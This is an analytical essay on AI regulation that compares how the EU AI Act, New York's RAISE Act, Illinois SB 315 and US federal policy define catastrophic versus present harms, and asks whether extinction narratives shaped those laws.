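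| EU AI Act, banned practices | Manipulation, social scoring, mass scraping of face images, emotion recognition at work and in education, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material | None | Do not sell or use such systems | 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for sexual images and abuse material |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights in areas such as recruitment, credit, education, policing, migration, critical infrastructure and medical devices | A use or product on the act's lists | Manage risks, check data, keep records, ensure human oversight | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
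| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Normally over 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Models with systemic risk | Write a safety framework, assess each risk before release, report to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary since July 2025 |
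| New York RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Over 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours, file a statement of ownership | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as New York | Same as New York | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027 for the statement of ownership, 1 January 2028 for the safety plan and audit |

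The American definition is much narrower than the EU's. Suppose a chatbot encourages users to harm themselves, and 60 of them die over a year, each after a separate conversation. New York and Illinois would not count this as a catastrophe, because the deaths did not arise from a single incident. It could be a systemic risk under the AI Act, whose definition includes foreseeable harm to public health that spreads at scale. The act's introductory text also lists harmful bias and discrimination as possible systemic risks, along with weapons and loss of control.

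The two American laws also leave out discrimination, deepfakes and most fraud, though other laws in those states may cover these harms. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and the RAISE Act is unusual in dealing with catastrophic harm.

### One definition in three states

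New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk almost exactly as California does in SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of New York's bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was stricter. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the state could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

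Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). The amended act doesn't forbid releasing a risky model, and its maximum penalties are a tenth of the original ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that the two states now require identical safety plans and transparency reports. New York has also created an office to oversee the law, which can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

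Illinois then used both laws as its model, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It added the audits that California's legislators had dropped. A large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. However, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass by following it.

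Copying explains the harms in these laws better than new warnings do. New York and Illinois even copied California's odd rule that a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The computing threshold was copied too. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces it to an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in 2023. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but three states now use its threshold to decide which models to regulate.

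The sponsors of the Illinois law described it quite differently. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen said it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The Daily Herald reports that Representative Daniel Didech said the harms were not theoretical and compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made safer without banning. We can't tell from the statute which description persuaded legislators to vote for it.

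Didech had earlier introduced a bill that combined frontier safety with the protection of children who use chatbots (Didech, in *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*). SB 315 contains only the frontier part. Illinois had already banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and restricted AI therapy by the time SB 315 became law, so the bill's narrower scope doesn't necessarily mean that catastrophic risk pushed out present harms. SB 315 also takes its definition of AI from a state law that protects people's voices and likenesses against digital copying.

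### From extinction to opportunity

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite Ursula von der Leyen's September 2023 speech, which repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction, as evidence that the narrative of catastrophic AI was already affecting policy. But the Commission had proposed the AI Act's bans and high-risk rules in April 2021. Parliamentary committees voted for duties on foundation models (an early term for general-purpose models) on 11 May 2023, 19 days before the Center published its warning.

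Talk of catastrophe may still have affected the act. The Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause appeared in March 2023, and negotiators agreed on the special duties for models with systemic risk that December, after von der Leyen's speech. But ChatGPT had also given legislators a reason to regulate general-purpose models, whether or not they believed AI could cause extinction.

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at the British summit in November 2023, used milder words than von der Leyen. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and did not mention extinction. It also said governments needed to address bias, privacy and fairness. The United States and China both signed, but the declaration imposed no duties.

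France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment. The same week, the Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. This was a loss for people suffering present harms, at a time when officials were talking about competitiveness rather than extinction.

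India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Its official themes were people, planet and progress. Safety had been in the summit's title a little over two years earlier. In New Delhi, safe and trusted AI was the subject of one of seven working groups, and the others covered subjects such as economic growth, science and access to computing power.

Catastrophic risk stayed in legislation after it faded from leaders' language. California, New York and Illinois all passed their frontier laws after Vance's speech. The EU's duties on general-purpose models also began to apply after it, but this is weaker evidence because the EU had written them earlier. The three state laws show that legislators can move in the opposite direction from the leaders who speak at summits. Framing may still have had an effect, since state legislators had their own reasons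 to talk about catastrophe.

### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States both took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes in 2025. When the British government set up its institute in 2023, the planned work included dangerous capabilities, effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and turned its focus away from bias, it gave the institute a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including present harms such as fraud and the creation of child sexual abuse images. The institute also continued to test agents for behaviour that could lead to a loss of control.

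The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had for too long been a pretext for regulations and censorship. His department told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems, and to oppose foreign rules that the department considered a needless burden on American technology. The announcement did not mention loss of control.

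Both governments kept studying weapons and cyberattacks, which are among the main ways misuse could cause a catastrophe, but they mostly stopped calling this work safety. The American change went further, because it gave an institute that tests companies' products the additional job of defending those companies against foreign regulators. Both new remits favoured harms that governments already treat as matters of security or crime, including present harms such as fraud and possible catastrophes such as biological attacks.

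### US federal policy

Biden's 2023 order covered both kinds of harm. It required companies to report on the largest models and federal agencies to address discrimination and AI's effects on workers. When Trump revoked the order, he removed both requirements. An administration that opposes regulation in general may not prioritize either kind of harm over the other.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order targeting state AI laws. According to IAPP, it called for Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. IAPP describes the RAISE Act as the first major state AI law to pass despite the order. The order criticised Colorado's law on AI discrimination by name, but said that a future federal law should not override the states' protections for children.

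Congress had meanwhile passed the Take It Down Act by a huge majority, and Trump signed it in May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The federal government wrote a binding rule on one present harm while dismantling rules on others. People across the political spectrum find fake sexual images repugnant and few companies want to defend them, while hiring software has many more defenders.

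By September 2026 Trump was calling fears about AI "a hoax". He also opposed efforts that might slow America in its race with China, Asianet Newsable reports. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one". This is a poor argument against a law, because aircraft safety is an engineering problem too, and the law still decides whether an airline may fly an unsafe plane.

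Trump's own policy soon became hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

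The accord calls for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The Illinois law also calls for them, and the state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to hire one, and up to $3 million for a repeat offence. A legislator who compared only the titles would probably expect the "Accord on Super Intelligence" to be tougher. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, he said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Springfield Business Journal reports. He blamed lobbying, but his speech was not evidence that it was the cause.

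### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models. Most of the rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from the same day, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI had come into force six days earlier. It postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year.

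The EU went ahead with rules for general-purpose models, which people associate with superintelligence, but postponed rules for recruitment programs that could unfairly reject applicants. Anyone who thinks that talk of extinction crowds out present harms could cite this sequence. But both sets of rules cover a mix of present and potentially catastrophic harms. The duties on general-purpose models include copyright, a present concern of writers and artists, and the postponed rules include those for critical infrastructure, where a failure could be catastrophic.

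The official reason for the delay was that harmonised standards and some national enforcement authorities were late, according to Legal 500's summary of the amendment's introductory text. The AI Act describes many high-risk duties in general terms and relies on these standards, which European standards bodies write, to specify what a company must do. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules" (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer, said companies could not realistically have met the original date, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*.

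This explains why the EU treated the two sets of rules differently. Providers of general-purpose models did not have to wait for harmonised standards, because they could use the code of practice. They did not have to wait for national authorities either, because the Commission's AI Office supervises them. There are also few of them, whereas the high-risk rules affect thousands of employers, banks and hospitals. Colorado had similar trouble with its broad law on AI discrimination, which it postponed by five months in 2025 after businesses complained.

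Missing standards only partly explain the delay, because the rules could have been set to start as soon as the standards were ready. The Commission proposed something close to this in November 2025, with the present dates as the latest possible ones. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which gives companies certainty but means the rules won't start early even if the standards are ready early.

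The delay will also have effects after it ends, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its developer later makes a significant change to its design. A company that first sells a recruitment program to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same program without meeting the new duties, but would have to meet them if it waited until January. The original act contained the same kind of exemption, but the amendment gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it.

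Lobbying may explain part of this. TRT World cites media reports that large American and European technology companies had pressed Brussels to ease the rules, and that Washington had also raised concerns. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk rules and those for general-purpose models. They got most of the pause they wanted for the high-risk rules, but none for general-purpose models. Lobbying alone doesn't easily explain why the rules for general-purpose models were not paused, since some of the world's richest companies have to follow them.

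The language around the amendment was about simplification and competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, takes this as a sign that the EU had partly listened to complaints about overregulation, but considers the changes more cosmetic than real. She writes that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" and would have preferred it to ease the high-risk duties themselves. If framing caused the delay, the frame was probably competitiveness, and people could think Europe had too many rules without believing that AI might cause extinction.

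The amendment also strengthened some protections against present harms. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it added bans on systems that create realistic intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and kept most deepfake-labelling duties on schedule. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendment also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they need it to detect and correct bias.

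Missing standards best explain why the EU delayed one set of rules and not the other. Lobbying and concern about competitiveness probably made a long delay easier to accept. Framing could also have mattered earlier, because a government that considers a subject urgent may find the experts and money to finish its guidance on time. Experts chosen by the Commission wrote the code of practice in about ten months, while the standards bodies had been working since 2023. But a few rules for a few companies may simply be quicker to write, and anyone who attributes the difference to fear of catastrophe would have to rule out that explanation.

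### Whether dominant narratives narrow the options

Some scholars make the broader claim that the most prominent stories about AI limit the policies people consider. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three groups. People who warn of extinction call for central control, accelerationists reject regulation because they see technology as the answer to nearly every problem, and critical scholars stress present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each group treats the future of AI as largely fixed, and that this draws attention away from moderate and flexible policies.

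They studied one text from each group: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warning of extinction, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of Timnit Gebru's institute. This is a reasonable way to learn how committed people think, but it can't show what legislators did, since none of the texts is a law or a record of drafting one. Manifestos are also meant to be uncompromising, so a sample of them will make the whole debate look more extreme than it is.

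Their description of the critical scholars is also hard to follow. They say some of these scholars consider reform futile, but also that the group favours regulation and influenced the AI Act. They say the act focuses on present harms, which is true of its bans and most of the uses it classes as high-risk, but not of its rules on systemic risk. The act contains rules that appeal to two of the three groups, so neither group's story stopped legislators from addressing the other's concerns.

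Bareis and colleagues make the stronger claim that the story of catastrophic AI is producing "political lock-in effects". They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, and not much discussion of the companies, infrastructure and politics that any AI system depends on. The review is useful evidence about academic writing, but for the effect on policy they rely mainly on examples, such as von der Leyen's speech and SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

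One of Oldenburg and Papyshev's examples is evidence against their theory. They write that the ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vance helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. But Andreessen wrote the manifesto that they use to represent the accelerationists, and Vance said in Paris that he would not be talking about safety. If they count both warnings of extinction and contempt for such warnings as signs that the extinction story is prevailing, hardly any event could count against their theory.

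Britain is a better test, because no government did more to put catastrophic risk on the world's agenda. That concern led it to organise the Bletchley summit and found the first AI safety institute, which was well funded. Yet the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) listed no bill on frontier models. Parliament had meanwhile responded to a present harm by making it a crime to create intimate deepfakes of adults without their consent.

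Illinois, the EU and Britain all regulated present harms while extinction was a prominent subject, so governments can deal with more than one kind of harm at a time. Attention to extinction could still take some attention away from present harms. Even a close match between the language used about AI and the laws passed would not prove that one caused the other. A more capable model might prompt both the warnings and the laws, and a legislator who already wants a law may choose whichever description will get it passed.

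The strongest evidence of narrowing comes from the drafts of the EU's code of practice. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that companies should assess. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this made assessing risks to fundamental rights voluntary. The final code requires companies that sign it to assess weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation in every case. They are also expected to look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones to pursue.

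Someone who fears narrowing would expect this, and Bareis and colleagues point out that Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned of catastrophe, chaired one of the working groups. But large companies were also pressing for a shorter code, and the third draft appeared a month after the Paris summit, when the EU was under pressure to regulate less. The drafters may also have thought that discrimination belonged in the high-risk rules. If so, they could not have foreseen that the EU would later postpone those rules to December 2027. Until then, a job applicant unfairly rejected by an AI system has to rely mainly on equality and data protection laws, most of which were passed before ChatGPT was released.
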